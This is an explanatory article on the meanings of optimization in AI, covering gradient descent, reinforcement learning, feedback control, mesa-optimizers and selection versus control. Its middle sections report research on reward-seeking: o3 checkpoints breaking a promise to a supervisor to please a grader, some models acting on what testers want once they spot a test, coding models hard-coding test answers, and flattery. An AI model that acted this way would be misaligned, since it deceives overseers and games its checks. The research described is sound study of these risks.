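# What optimization means in AI systems and how it relates to control

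## Objectives, search and feedback loops

Optimization means choosing the best available option by some measure, such as the shortest delivery route or the wing with the least drag. In mathematics, the word refers to both a kind of problem and the methods for solving it. Artificial intelligence researchers also use it to describe behaviour, calling a system an optimizer when it keeps reaching the same result despite obstacles. Control theory, the branch of engineering behind thermostats and autopilots, studies similar behaviour in systems that measure how far they are from a chosen value and correct the difference. An AI system may optimize in one of these senses and not in another, so calling it an optimizer is unclear unless the sense is specified.

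### Optimization problems

In their 2026 lecture notes *Introduction to Convex Optimization*, Davenport and Romberg break an optimization problem into three parts: variables that somebody can choose, an objective function that gives every option a number for a process to make as high or as low as possible, and a constraint set that separates the permitted options from the rest. A solution is a permitted option that no other permitted option beats. If f is the objective function and lower is better, x̂ is a solution when f(x̂) ≤ f(x) for every permitted x. The same definition covers maximization, since whatever minimizes f maximizes −f.

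When a van has ten parcels to deliver, the options are the 3,628,800 orders in which the driver could visit the addresses, the objective function is the total distance, and a constraint might be that the van must return by six. The problem has no solution if no order gets the van back in time. It may also have more than one, because without one-way streets a route is the same length in reverse.

In *Convex Optimization*, Boyd, Vandenberghe and Nobel separate two tasks: a person states the problem, and an algorithm picks the option. Many such algorithms work by search: they generate several options, score them and keep the better ones. With ten addresses, a computer can score every route. With forty it cannot, so a common method is to start from any route, swap two stops, keep the change if the route gets shorter, and repeat until no swap shortens it. Methods that test only options close to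 the current one are called "local". They can handle large problems but, as Boyd and colleagues point out, they do not show how far the result is from the best one.

### How machine learning uses them

In machine learning, the options are the possible settings of a model. A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers called parameters, and a large language model has billions of them or more. The objective function is a loss, which measures how badly the model's outputs fit the data. For a model learning to predict text, the loss is high when the model gave a low probability to the word that came next.

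Training usually means gradient descent. MIT's *Gradient Descent* gives the standard picture of a hilly surface whose height at each point is the loss for that setting of the parameters. The algorithm starts at some point, finds the direction of steepest descent, takes a small step that way, and repeats. A number called the learning rate scales the steps. When the dataset is too large to use all at once, the algorithm estimates the slope from a random subset.

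A small change in learning rate can determine whether gradient descent reaches a minimum. Dive into Deep Learning's *Landscapes and Gradient Descent* gives the example of a valley that curves twenty times as sharply across as along. At a learning rate of 0.476, gradient descent takes 47 steps to cover 99% of the distance to the bottom. At 0.49 it takes 113. At 0.5 it never reaches the bottom, because each step across the valley lands exactly as far up the opposite side.

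On a convex surface, which is roughly bowl-shaped, any local minimum is also the lowest point overall, and simple methods provably find it. A neural network's loss surface is not convex. Davenport and Romberg observe that people who train networks ignore this and apply gradient descent, which loses the guarantees but can still be effective.

Reinforcement learning handles cases where nobody can supply the right answer but something can score the result. In the *Introduction* to their reinforcement learning textbook, Sutton and Barto describe a policy as a mapping from the situations a learner perceives to the actions it takes. At each step the environment returns a number, the reward, and the problem is to find a policy that collects as much reward as possible over the long run. The learner has to discover good actions by trying them, including some that look inferior at the time. Rewards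 may also arrive late. For example, a program learning tic-tac-toe can learn to set traps that succeed only several moves later.

A language model also fits this scheme. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) defines the state as the text so far and the action as the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The model is the policy, since it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The environment can be any external evaluator. According to *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026), it is most often a reward model, a second model trained on people's ratings to predict which answers they prefer. Developers call this arrangement reinforcement learning from human feedback.

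### Feedback loops

In a feedback loop, something measures a system's output, and the measurement changes what the system does next. Pearson's *An Overview and Brief History of Feedback Control*, a chapter from an engineering textbook, introduces the parts with a household furnace. The controlled variable is the room temperature, and the set-point is the temperature the loop should maintain, say 65°F. A sensor in the thermostat reads the temperature. The controller subtracts the reading from the set-point to get the error, and if the room is too cold, it turns on the furnace, which is the actuator, the device that can change the controlled variable. The room warms to slightly above the set-point, the furnace goes off, the room cools to slightly below, and the cycle repeats. A disturbance is an outside influence that pushes the controlled variable away from its set-point, such as an open door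 or heat leaking through the walls. The controller doesn't have to predict either one, because both show up in the error.

The loop holds steady only the temperature at the sensor. The textbook gives an example from one author's home, where new ovens were installed on the other side of the wall from the thermostat. When the ovens are on during a cold day, they warm the thermostat, so the heating shuts off and the study gets cold.

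The gain is how large a correction the controller makes for a given error. The same chapter shows its effect with a simplified cruise control, in which each degree of throttle adds 10 mph and a 1% uphill grade reduces the speed by 5 mph. An open-loop controller, which ignores the speedometer, sets the throttle at 6.5 degrees for 65 mph, and the car slows to 60 mph on a 1% hill. A closed-loop controller that opens the throttle 10 degrees for every mph of error loses about 0.05 mph on the same hill. With this controller, the car runs at about 64.4 mph on level ground, slightly below the target, because the throttle opens only when there is an error.

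A higher gain would shrink both errors, but only up to a point, because every real loop has some delay between a correction and its effect at the sensor. A radiator, for example, keeps heating a room after the boiler has stopped. With a modest gain, the overshoot is small and dies away. But if the gain is high and the delay is long, each correction takes effect after the error that prompted it has gone, and the variable swings further and further past the set-point.

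The furnace is an example of negative feedback, which acts against the error. Positive feedback adds to a change that has already occurred. For example, a microphone near its own loudspeaker picks up the amplified sound and sends it back to be amplified again, until the system squeals.

A thermostat responds to the current temperature error without comparing alternative series of corrections. In optimal control, the designer defines a total cost for the whole run, and an algorithm looks for the corrections that minimize it. For a house, the cost might be the sum over all hours of (temperature − 65)² + λ × (gas burned), where λ sets the weight of fuel against comfort. If λ is large, the best plan lets the house run cool. Sutton and Barto describe a refinery controller that trades off yield, cost and quality without sticking to the set-points that the engineers first suggested. They also formalize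 reinforcement learning as the optimal control of a process that the learner only partly knows.

"Control" here has its engineering sense, which FBSwiki's *Introduction* defines as the use of algorithms and feedback in engineered systems. The term "AI control" also refers to methods for overseeing AI systems that may be untrustworthy.

### Three uses of "optimization"

Sutton and Barto warn that "reinforcement learning" names a problem, a class of methods and a field, and that failing to distinguish the problem from the methods causes many confusions. "Optimization" is similarly ambiguous. It can mean the stated problem, with its objective function and permitted options, or the process that works on the problem, such as gradient descent or swapping stops on a route. It can also describe the behaviour of something that acts as if it were choosing the best option, without specifying how it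 does so.

Descriptions of this last sort are common well outside AI. Boyd and colleagues mention models in which organisms maximize reproductive success and currents in a circuit minimize total power. They call all but the circuit model very crude, though often successful. The currents minimize power even though nothing in the wires compares one set of currents with another. LessWrong's wiki entry *Optimization*, which the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky revised in May 2026, describes optimization as "a viewpoint we take on a process", worth taking when it makes outcomes easier to predict. For example, someone playing the chess program Stockfish can predict that they will lose but not the moves. By contrast, the way to predict which pit a ball rolling down a rugged mountain will stop in is from the local slope, not by assuming that the ball is heading for the bottom.

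Skalse (2019), in *Two senses of “optimizer”*, draws a related distinction between a system that runs an algorithm on a computational problem and a system that pushes its surroundings in some direction. Many systems do only one of these.

A thermostat resembles an optimizer in its behaviour but in little else. Anyone who knows it is set to 65°F can predict that the room will be near that temperature this evening, without knowing the weather. But an ordinary thermostat only compares the measured temperature with the set temperature, without using an objective function or evaluating alternative actions.

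A typical chess program searches by generating moves, following the possible replies, scoring the resulting positions and keeping the best move. Whether assuming that it will achieve its goal also predicts the result depends on its strength and its opponent. Against an amateur, "Stockfish will win" is an excellent prediction. A weak program that looks one move ahead also searches, but assuming that it will reach checkmate does very little to predict how its games end.

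Language models are harder to classify. During training, gradient descent adjusts their parameters towards objectives set by developers, first low loss and later high reward. When the finished model produces text, its parameters normally stay fixed and it computes probabilities for the next token without using the loss. It may still search, for instance by drafting several repairs to a program, running the tests on each and submitting the one that passes. Experiments are needed to determine whether anything similar happens inside the network. Describing a model's behaviour in terms of a goal is also more useful for some tasks than others. Assuming that a coding agent will get the tests to pass can predict its results better than any guess about its next edit, but no comparable goal helps much in predicting how a model will continue a shopping list.

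### Purpose, and the missing definition

*Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) was an early attempt to describe goals in engineering terms. It grew out of Wiener and Bigelow's wartime work on predicting the paths of aircraft for anti-aircraft guns and, as Pickering recounts in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, became central to the founding of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and animals. The paper considers only how an object's outputs relate to its inputs, not the object's internal structure. It proposes that behaviour is purposeful when it is controlled by negative feedback, in which the remaining distance from the goal corrects what the object does. A target-seeking torpedo meets this definition, but a clock does not, because although somebody built it for a purpose, its movement is not directed at a final state.

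Rosenblueth and colleagues also recognized purposeful acts that no feedback guides along the way, such as a snake's strike at a frog, which is too fast to correct. They reserved the word "teleological" for purposeful behaviour guided by feedback, like the torpedo's. By that narrower definition, a thermostat is teleological, but a program searching a fixed chess diagram for a mate arguably is not, because no outside signal corrects it as it works.

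Agent foundations, the theoretical study of what agents are and how they behave, still has no accepted formal definition of an optimizing system, according to *Defining optimization* by the research group Dovetail. Dovetail's *Optimization* adds that researchers also disagree about the intuitive idea. One difficulty is that someone can declare whatever a system ends up doing to have been its target. Flint (2020), in *The ground of optimization*, identifies optimization by a system's tendency to move from many starting states to a few target states despite disturbance. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) defines an optimizer as a mathematical map that takes a target function, a starting probability distribution over states of the world and a number for optimizing power, and returns a new distribution. At zero power the distribution stays the same, and as power grows without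 limit the probability concentrates where the target function is high. The definition does not specify the mechanism that moves the probability.

A person can learn a lot about a real system without a settled definition of optimization by working in steps. The first step is to identify what does the optimizing, which for a language model could be the training run, the model or a larger system around it, and what it works on. The next is to decide whether the optimizer searches among options or steers as it goes (Abram Demski calls these selection and control processes), and then to write down what its feedback loop measures, compares and changes. The person can then disturb the system to see whether it returns to a target, and measure how strongly it optimizes. After that, it makes sense to infer which goal, if any, the behaviour serves, and to look inside the system for a model of the world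 and a search process. The last two questions are whether the design should maximize a quantity or hold it at a level, and how people can correct a system that resists disturbance.

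## Naming what is optimized and what does the optimizing

The claim that a chat model "optimizes for helpfulness" could be about the training run, a program that picks among the model's answers, or the model itself. These change different things and get their scores from different places. The first step in judging a system is therefore to list the candidates and ask of each one what it changes, which score it improves, and who or what supplies the score. For a typical chat model, the answers look like this:

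| Candidate | What it changes | Score | Source of the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | The model's parameters | Prediction loss on existing text | The text itself |
| Supervised fine-tuning | The model's parameters | Prediction loss on example answers | Whoever wrote or chose the examples |
| Reinforcement learning | The model's parameters | Reward for a whole answer or task | A reward model, a language model acting as judge, or a checking program |
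| Best-of-n wrapper | Which draft the user receives | A rating or test result for each draft | A reward model or a set of tests |
| The finished model | Its output, and anything it acts on | Unknown, possibly none | Whatever training left in the parameters |

### The candidates in one chat model

In pretraining, the loss for a single token is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The loss is 1.39 if p was 0.25, and 0.69 if p was 0.5. Nobody has to grade the predictions, because the document already contains the next token. Supervised fine-tuning uses the same loss but replaces the web text with examples of good answers, so the people who choose the examples decide what counts as good.

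In reinforcement learning, the model writes a whole answer or works through a whole task, and a grader scores the result. This stage used to be small. Lambert (2026), in *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs*, reports that it took about 5% as many GPU-hours as pretraining for DeepSeek R1, released in January 2025, and more than 1.7 times as many for Reflection AI's Beam, released in October 2026. GPU-hours overstate the shift somewhat, since much of the time goes into generating answers, but "a system trained to predict text" is now a poor summary of how a chat model got its behaviour. Large runs cover about a million environments, or separate tasks with their own scoring. Some developers also train several specialist models and then train a single final model to imitate them, which makes the specialists another source of scores.

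A best-of-n wrapper is an ordinary program around the model. It samples n drafts from the model, scores them and returns the best. If a coding model solves a problem on 20% of its attempts, ten independent attempts include at least one success 89% of the time (1 − 0.8¹⁰). If reliable tests pick out that success, the user sees a system that is right 89% of the time, although the model's parameters have not changed.

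Among the possible optimizers, the finished model is the one whose goal is hardest to identify. Its developers know which scores they used to train it, but they did not write a goal into it, and it may not have one.

### The bottle cap

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) proposed a strict definition that helps with this last case. A system is an optimizer if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score well on an objective function it explicitly represents. By this definition, whether a system is an optimizer depends on the algorithm it runs, not on how good its results are.

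Hubinger and colleagues use a bottle cap as an example of something that is optimized but is not an optimizer. A cap keeps water in a bottle reliably, but it runs no algorithm and compares no alternatives. The optimizer was the person who searched through possible designs for one that would hold water. Hubinger and colleagues place most image classifiers in the same category because training optimized them for low error, but a classifier does not generally search for anything when it labels a photograph.

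Gradient descent meets the definition because it searches through parameter settings for ones with low loss. So does the best-of-n wrapper. A neural network can also meet it. TreeQN does so by design, since it looks ahead through a tree of possible future states before it rates an action. Hubinger and colleagues were more concerned with networks that learn to search during training because searching helps with the task, though no one planned it. They named such a network a mesa-optimizer, from the Greek for "below". It is also called a learned optimizer. The term refers to the whole network and what it computes, not to a small agent inside it.

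If training produces a learned optimizer, there are two optimizers, each with its own objective. Developers specify the training process's base objective, such as expected reward. The learned optimizer's objective is whatever led to good scores during training. After training ends, only the learned optimizer's objective affects what the model does.

The goal a trained agent pursues can differ from the objective it was trained on without anybody noticing. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that learns to navigate mazes in which every door is red. The developers give it a reward of 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise. "Reach a door" and "reach something red" earn identical rewards in every training maze, so training cannot favour either one. In a maze with blue doors and red objects that are not doors, an agent with the second goal skilfully navigates to a red object instead of a door.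 Evolution is a looser analogy. It selected humans for passing on their genes, yet people pursue other things and sometimes decide not to have children.

A design can therefore fail in two ways. The base objective may differ from what the developers wanted, which Hubinger and colleagues call an outer alignment problem, or the learned optimizer's objective may differ from the base objective, which they call an inner alignment problem.

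Hubinger and colleagues' definition classifies a system by its internal workings, which are hard to observe. They also acknowledge that search may be neither necessary nor sufficient for a system to pursue a coherent objective. A model that doesn't meet the definition could still push persistently towards some outcome.

### Whether reward becomes the goal

In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner (2022) argued that a sufficiently capable model trained with reinforcement learning need not end up pursuing reward, as many people have assumed it will. Turner calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if it reliably prefers reward without the task to the task without reward. For example, an agent rewarded for eating pizza would qualify if it chose reward without pizza over pizza without reward. Unlike Hubinger's definition, this one does not require the agent to represent reward or search for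 it.

The argument depends on what reward does in the training algorithm. In policy-gradient methods, a common family for training chat models, the update after each answer is roughly:

change in parameters = learning rate × (reward − average reward) × direction that makes this answer more likely

Suppose the model writes four answers to an algebra problem. Two are correct and score 1, and two are wrong and score 0, so the average is 0.5. The update makes the correct answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. The reward sets the size and sign of the change, but the model doesn't have to receive it as an input. The update strengthens whatever computation produced the correct answers, which may be plain algebra.

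Betley (2026), in *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns*, repeats Turner's example of an AI that grabs a piece of trash whenever its trash detector responds near the centre of its view. Rewarding the AI for collecting trash strengthens this pattern, even though nothing in the pattern refers to reward. A thought about reward can grow stronger only if the model first has the thought and the thought contributes to a good score.

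In 2023, Turner added a note limiting the essay to model-free policy-gradient methods, which train a policy without a built-in way to predict the consequences of actions. The limit matters because a planning program that predicts the reward of each possible plan and carries out the highest-scoring one is designed to maximize predicted reward.

The usual reply accepts Turner's account of the algorithm but disputes what follows from it. A chat model's training text contains a lot about tests, graders and reward, so reasoning such as "what will the tests check?" can appear early in reinforcement learning. When that reasoning raises the score, the update strengthens it like any other computation. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* adds that reward-seeking is a natural hypothesis because the goal is simple and needs no extra reasoning. Besides working out what scores well, a model with a different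 goal would have to work out, on each task, that scoring well now would serve that goal later.

So the disagreement is about how often such reasoning appears and whether it works better than the alternatives, and experiments can test both.

### Testing for reward-seeking in o3

A model pursuing the grader's approval and a model pursuing the intended task behave identically whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) separates the two by changing what a model believes about its grader. It defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards.

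The researchers, from OpenAI and the AI safety organization Apollo Research, began with checkpoints (copies of a model saved at different points in training) from a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3. The run aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. They made two copies of each checkpoint and trained each copy further on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. The other set reverses the preferences. Both copies then faced the same coding task, which the model could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

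Højmark and colleagues could have put the grader's preference in the prompt, but a model might disbelieve a strange claim there, or recognize that it is being tested and do what it thinks the testers want. In trials, some models responded in this second way. One wrote that it should side with users because graders would reward that.

The late checkpoint broke its promise 87% of the time after learning that the grader rewards finishing the task, and 9% of the time after learning that the grader rewards honesty. For an earlier checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points during training. The gap is more informative than either rate alone, because both sets of documents made the early checkpoint break its promise less often than before. The researchers suspect that so much text about honesty made honesty more salient in general.

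A broader set of tests suggests that the late checkpoint had not simply become more responsive to whatever the documents contained. Højmark and colleagues taught the models different parties' preferences about trivial matters of coding style, such as double quotes, and measured whose preference the models followed across 14 coding evaluations. When the documents described a conflict between the grader and users or developers, the models increasingly followed the grader's preference as training went on, though the strength of the trend varied between evaluations. When the conflict was between two other authorities, the results changed comparatively little.

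The team also tested gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, and a version of it trained to cheat on tests. The average shift in the grader's favour was 33 percentage points for the ordinary model and 86 for the cheating one.

In this run, the model's choices depended heavily on what it thought would earn reward, which counts against any reading of Turner on which a trained model's choices will not depend on such beliefs. These results do not settle whether the model values reward for its own sake, which was part of Turner's claim, because the measure gives the same result for a model that seeks the grader's approval as a means to something else. They also do not show that the late checkpoint is a learned optimizer in Hubinger's sense, because a model could follow its beliefs about the grader without searching through any options.

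The effect did not replicate in Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers (vigji, 2026, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*). The replication was one person's course project, and Olmo 3 and o3 differ in too many ways for the comparison to show why the results differed. Still, it is a reason not to assume that every model trained this way becomes a reward-seeker.

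### When training favours it

A simple model helps to explain why one run might produce reward-seeking and another might not. Let p be the share of a model's attempts that involve reasoning about the grader. Let a be the average score of those attempts and b the average score of the rest. The replicator equation, which biologists use to describe how a trait spreads through a population, gives:

rate of change of p = k × p × (1 − p) × (a − b)

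where k sets the speed. Reasoning about the grader spreads while it gives an advantage, meaning while a is larger than b. But b also rises as the model gets better at the task itself. If it catches up with a, the advantage disappears and p stops growing, perhaps while it is still tiny.

*Physics of RL*, a LessWrong post, builds a toy model of this kind with many environments. The outcome depends on how large the initial advantage is, how quickly the model improves at each way of solving the task, and how far learning in one environment carries over to others. Variety matters because of this carry-over. Suppose p, the probability of reasoning about the grader, starts at 1%, and the advantage in any one environment lasts just long enough to multiply the odds of such reasoning by 1.65. One environment raises p to only 1.6%. If ten environments each contribute the same factor and the effect carries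 over fully, the odds rise about 150-fold and p reaches 60%.

In the toy model's simulations, reward-seeking can start out rarer and still become dominant if training covers enough different environments. This result depends on the strong assumptions that every attempt is one of two types and that getting better at the task does not improve attempts that involve reasoning about the grader. One commenter objected that reasoning about the grader uses resources, and that training should not favour it if it works only in combination with skill at the task. The commenter also pointed out that arithmetic carries over between environments too, so variety favours general strategies of all kinds, including harmless ones.

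Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, formalizes this sort of reasoning in a framework called Trait Selection Decomposition. A trait is any feature of a model's behaviour that can become more or less common during training. The framework quantifies the training pressures that cause these changes, and the researchers checked it against several reinforcement learning pipelines and models. Its measurements give researchers a shared way to test arguments about why traits spread, most of which have so far been qualitative.

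If the toy model's link between variety and reward-seeking holds for large commercial runs, moving towards a million environments makes reward-seeking more likely. Developers still have a good reason to add variety, because it makes models more capable. The o3 results are consistent with the link but do not test it, since Højmark and colleagues followed one run over time rather than comparing runs with more and less variety.

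### Common mistakes

The most common mistake is to infer a model's goal from its loss function. A chat model whose goal was low prediction loss would have reason to steer conversations towards predictable text, for instance by persuading the user to type the same word over and over. Chat models do not do this. In reinforcement learning, the mistake becomes apparent when an agent is in a situation that training did not cover. In one well-known case that Højmark and colleagues mention, an agent rewarded for collecting a coin had instead learned to run to the right. Both goals earned full reward in training, so the reward function could not reveal which one the agent had learned. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) studied more than 100 training sequences, tested the agents in more than 250 unfamiliar environments, and found that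 the most noticeable features of the training environments drive how agents generalize. Predicting an agent's behaviour therefore requires knowing what stood out during training as well as what earned reward.

People can easily credit a model with work done by a wrapper that requests several drafts and uses a test to select one. If the success rate falls from 89% to 20% when the model writes a single draft with no selection, most of the apparent skill came from repeated drafting and a good test. This also affects safety, since a wrapper with a weak test will pick drafts that exploit the weakness, even if the model rarely produces them.

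A coding model that writes the expected answers directly into its program may be seeking reward, or it may be repeating a habit that training strengthened, with no representation of a grader. Cheating on tests therefore doesn't prove that a model seeks reward. A reward-seeking model should stop cheating once it believes that the grader penalizes cheating, while a habit should continue. Reward-seeking and habit may also occur together in the same model, as the results for gpt-oss-120b suggest.

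Developers can also repair the wrong part. Suppose a chat model flatters its users. The developers can give the reward model pairs of answers that differ only in flattery. If the reward model rates the flattering answers higher, reinforcement learning did what it was set up to do, and the developers need to fix how the reward model scores answers. If it rates the plain answers higher and the chat model flatters anyway, a better reward model may not help, and the developers need to find out what the chat model learned instead.

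## Telling search from feedback correction

*Selection vs Control* (Demski, 2019) argues that the word "optimization" covers two kinds of process that people should keep apart. A selection process can try and score many options before anyone uses one, as when a best-of-n wrapper discards nine bad drafts and returns the tenth. A control process acts once through time and must steer as it goes, as a guided missile does on its only flight. Someone who confuses the two may judge an algorithm by the wrong standard, for instance by objecting that a search tried thousands of bad options when only its last one mattered.

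### Simulated annealing and the heat-seeking missile

Demski's example of selection is simulated annealing, a search method named after the slow cooling of metal. Applied to a van's route, it tries swapping stops and keeps any swap that shortens the route. It also keeps a swap that adds d kilometres with probability e^(−d/T), where T is a "temperature" that falls during the run. At T = 5, it keeps a swap that adds 5 km 37% of the time, and at T = 1, less than 1%. Early in the run, it can therefore leave a mediocre route that no single swap would improve.

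An algorithm that plans a van's route can construct any route and score it directly. Trying a bad route doesn't lengthen a good one, and the van drives only the final route.

A heat-seeking missile has none of these advantages. Its sensor detects where the heat is coming from, and its fins turn it that way. The readings give only partial feedback. They can show that the target has moved left, but not whether the missile will hit it. By the time it hits or misses, it is too late to correct its course. Each turn also changes which paths are still possible. *Control vs Selection*, a later forum post, describes how selection would solve the same problem. Someone would use a device to teleport to any point in space and back until they found the target.

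This difference affects how people can judge performance. They can compare the van's route with a randomly chosen one, because the possible routes and the objective function are both explicit. The missile flies only once, so any comparison requires assuming what would have happened otherwise, for example that it would have flown unguided.

Demski was responding to Hubinger and colleagues, whose definition of an optimizer requires an internal search. A missile that tracks its target with a simple world model and calculates its turns from a formula doesn't meet the definition, because it doesn't search. A plant doesn't meet it either, although plants achieve complicated things in complicated surroundings. Demski thought that systems become "agent-like" at some point before they begin to search, and that a powerful controller without search could be severely misaligned. Such a controller would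 not explicitly plan to behave well only until it could get away with behaving badly. But Demski cautioned that researchers do not understand learned optimizers well enough to be confident about this.

### Four possible criteria

Demski considered four ways to turn the examples into a rule, and none of them fully worked.

The quality of feedback is one sign of whether a process is selection or control, but it isn't a reliable test. A selection process typically gets a good score for each option, while a control process gets its full score too late to use. If scoring takes almost no computation, a program can score every option and take the best. If scoring even one option takes too much computation, the program has to commit to a single option and try to make it a good one, which is control. However, Demski counts stochastic gradient descent as selection even though it gets only a noisy estimate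 of the slope, and counts chess programs as selection even though they cannot calculate the true value of most moves. Similarly, a thermostat would still be a controller if its thermometer were perfect.

Another possible criterion is whether a choice changes the options available later. A chess player who loses a queen has different moves available afterwards, whereas a route-planning program can return to any route. The multi-armed bandit, a problem named after slot machines, is a counterexample. Suppose one machine pays out on 60% of plays and another on 40%, and the player doesn't know which is which. Earlier plays never change the odds, but a player who tries each machine 100 times before settling on one gives up about 20 wins by playing the worse machine. Demski classes this as control because every choice brings a real gain or loss as well as information.

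That suggests distinguishing offline algorithms, where only the end result matters, from online algorithms, where every result matters as it happens. A developer can let gradient descent produce useless networks for a million steps, but would not want to run it on a live website, where a bad update affects users immediately. Demski considered this the best of the definitions but found a counterexample in evolution. Natural selection tries variants and keeps some, which makes it a selection process, but it also looks online, since it never stops to deliver a final output. One commenter concluded instead that evolution may not be such an obvious case of selection.

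The last possibility is that selection describes what happens inside a system, while control describes its effect. A selection process has options, attempts and scores, but a controller can have anything inside as long as it steers well. However, a definition based only on effects is too broad. Another commenter argued that a bottle cap is a proportional controller, because it pushes back in proportion to the pressure from inside until it breaks.

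Researchers can also analyse either kind of process from inside or outside. They look at training from outside when they ask how well the resulting network handles data that was not used to train it. They look at a controller from inside when they try to identify parts that act as beliefs, goals or plans. Decision theory goes further and treats a control problem as a choice among strategies that can be compared mathematically, even if the controller itself compares nothing. Demski therefore suspected that "selection" and "control" refer to two kinds of analysis rather than two kinds of object, but admitted to still being somewhat confused.

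If this is right, the same system can be both selection and control, depending on the question. A large training run is selection for someone who will use only the final model, but it is closer to control for engineers who can afford only one full run and must decide what to do when the loss suddenly rises halfway through.

### Controllers with a search inside

A chess program is a control process during a game, because every move counts and it can't take any of them back. To choose a move, it runs a search in which it can take back as many moves as it needs to. Gundawar, Li and Bertsekas (2024), in *Superior Computer Chess with Model Predictive Control, Reinforcement Learning, and Rollout*, write the game in control engineers' notation:

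next position = f(current position, own move, opponent's reply)

The opponent's reply is treated as a disturbance. Their program considers every legal move, uses one chess engine to predict the reply and another to score the resulting position, and plays the move with the best score. Built on the Stockfish engine, it beat Stockfish itself by very large margins when time was short and by smaller margins when there was more time. It uses far more computation, about 60 predictions and evaluations in total for a position with 30 legal moves. If the engine that predicts replies is weak, the program may choose a disastrous move because it expects a poor reply.

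Model predictive control applies this arrangement to machines. The controller measures the current state and uses a world model to find the series of actions with the best predicted score over a limited period, called the horizon. It carries out only the first action, then measures the state and plans again.

Suppose a room is at 62°F and should be at 65°F. It loses 1 degree an hour, and the heating can add 0, 2 or 4 degrees an hour. The penalty for each hour is the squared distance from 65°F at the end of the hour, plus 0.1 for each degree of heating. With a two-hour horizon, there are nine possible plans. The best is full heating followed by none, which should give 65°F and then 64°F, for a total penalty of 1.4. The controller turns the heating to full, but somebody opens a window, and after an hour the room is still at 62°F. A controller that followed the original plan would now turn the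 heating off, but a model predictive controller makes a new plan from 62°F and leaves the heating at full.

*Improving greenhouse fruit-production control by integrating reinforcement learning* (2026) uses this method in a simulated greenhouse. Each optimization is slow to solve, so the controller may look only an hour ahead and can miss later consequences. Similarly, a chess program can't search to the end of most games, so it stops after some number of moves and uses a score for the position in place of the rest of the game. Controllers can also add an estimate of the cost beyond the horizon, which reinforcement learning can provide. *Synthesis of Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* (Reiter, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2025) cites work that describes the game-playing program AlphaZero as a form of model predictive control because of this similarity.

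A system can have several layers. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) describes a drone whose planner produces a new path about 10 times a second, while a separate flight controller makes about 200 corrections a second to keep the drone on that path. The planner can therefore be a search even though the flight controller, which moves the motors, only corrects errors.

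Training is another kind of nesting, in which a search produces a controller. Developers can train a neural network to control a robot by running it many times in a physics simulator, where falls do no damage. The finished network maps what the robot senses to what it does, and may not compare alternatives. As Reiter and colleagues explain, reinforcement learning improves such a mapping through experience, whereas model predictive control solves an optimization problem at every step. Two robots may therefore walk equally well even if only one of them is searching as it walks.

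A search can also contain something like a controller. Each evaluation uses time the algorithm can't recover, so choosing what to try next is itself a control problem. Bayesian optimization, a method for slow or expensive experiments, builds a model of how good the untried options are likely to be and uses it to choose the next test.

### Searching in the world or in a model

Systems that search also differ in where they compare their options. Suppose a newspaper has twenty possible headlines for an article. It can search in the world by showing each one to a thousand readers and counting the clicks, or it can search in a model by having a program predict the clicks for all twenty before anyone sees them.

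The newspaper can build the model before it knows what tomorrow's article will be, and then use it for hundreds of articles. Bad headlines also do no harm if they score poorly in the model, because readers never see them. But the model's scores for some headlines may be too high, and the search will tend to pick those. A test on real readers avoids this source of error, although some readers have to see the bad headlines. Similarly, feedback controllers often work well even when engineers' models of the system are slightly wrong.

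Searching in a model is not exactly the same as selection. Evolution is a selection process, but it tests organisms in the world, as a thermostat tests its corrections on a real room. *Control vs Selection* associates selection with work done in the mind, such as comparing several blueprints before building a house, and control with starting to build and making changes along the way. It leaves open whether other people would accept this reading, and evolution is a good reason not to.

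In a review of Demski's essay, Adam Shimi preferred to drop this definition of control and distinguish internal structure from behaviour. He used "internal optimization" to mean search, and "external optimization" to mean the behaviour of an optimizing system in Flint's sense, which keeps ending up in a few target states. He thought that anything that does internal optimization also does external optimization, but not the reverse. Another commenter objected that a search only finds options that are good according to its model. For example, a navigation program with an out-of-date map may search flawlessly and still send drivers to a closed bridge. Shimi replied that the search still pushes the program's own memory towards a small set of states. This reply supports his claim only if the computer's memory counts as the thing being optimized, and people who worry about AI systems usually care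 about what happens outside the computer.

Some optimization involves neither search nor feedback correction. A program can minimize (x − 3)² by setting the derivative, 2(x − 3), to zero and solving for x, which gives x = 3. This answer is exact, and the program finds it without comparing candidate values of x or measuring an error.

### Goals as models

Selection and control also suggest different ideas of what a goal is. A selection process needs a score for each option, so we naturally think of its goal as a utility function, a rule that assigns a number to every possible state of the world. In *On Goal-Models*, Ngo (2026) proposes that an intelligent agent's goal is often more like a world model, except that it represents how the agent wants the world to be. The agent compares this goal model with its world model and acts to bring the world closer to the goal.

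Ngo gives the example of a cathedral builder, who may have a detailed idea of how all the parts should fit together without being able to put a number on every other possible cathedral. Similarly, a rocket steering towards a target checks whether it is on course and adjusts, without calculating how bad each possible miss would be. In Ngo's terms, utility functions are "global but shallow" and goal-models are "local but deep". Steering works best when the agent is already close to what it wants. For example, a chief executive can keep a company on course, but a high school student who hopes to run a company first has to choose among plans.

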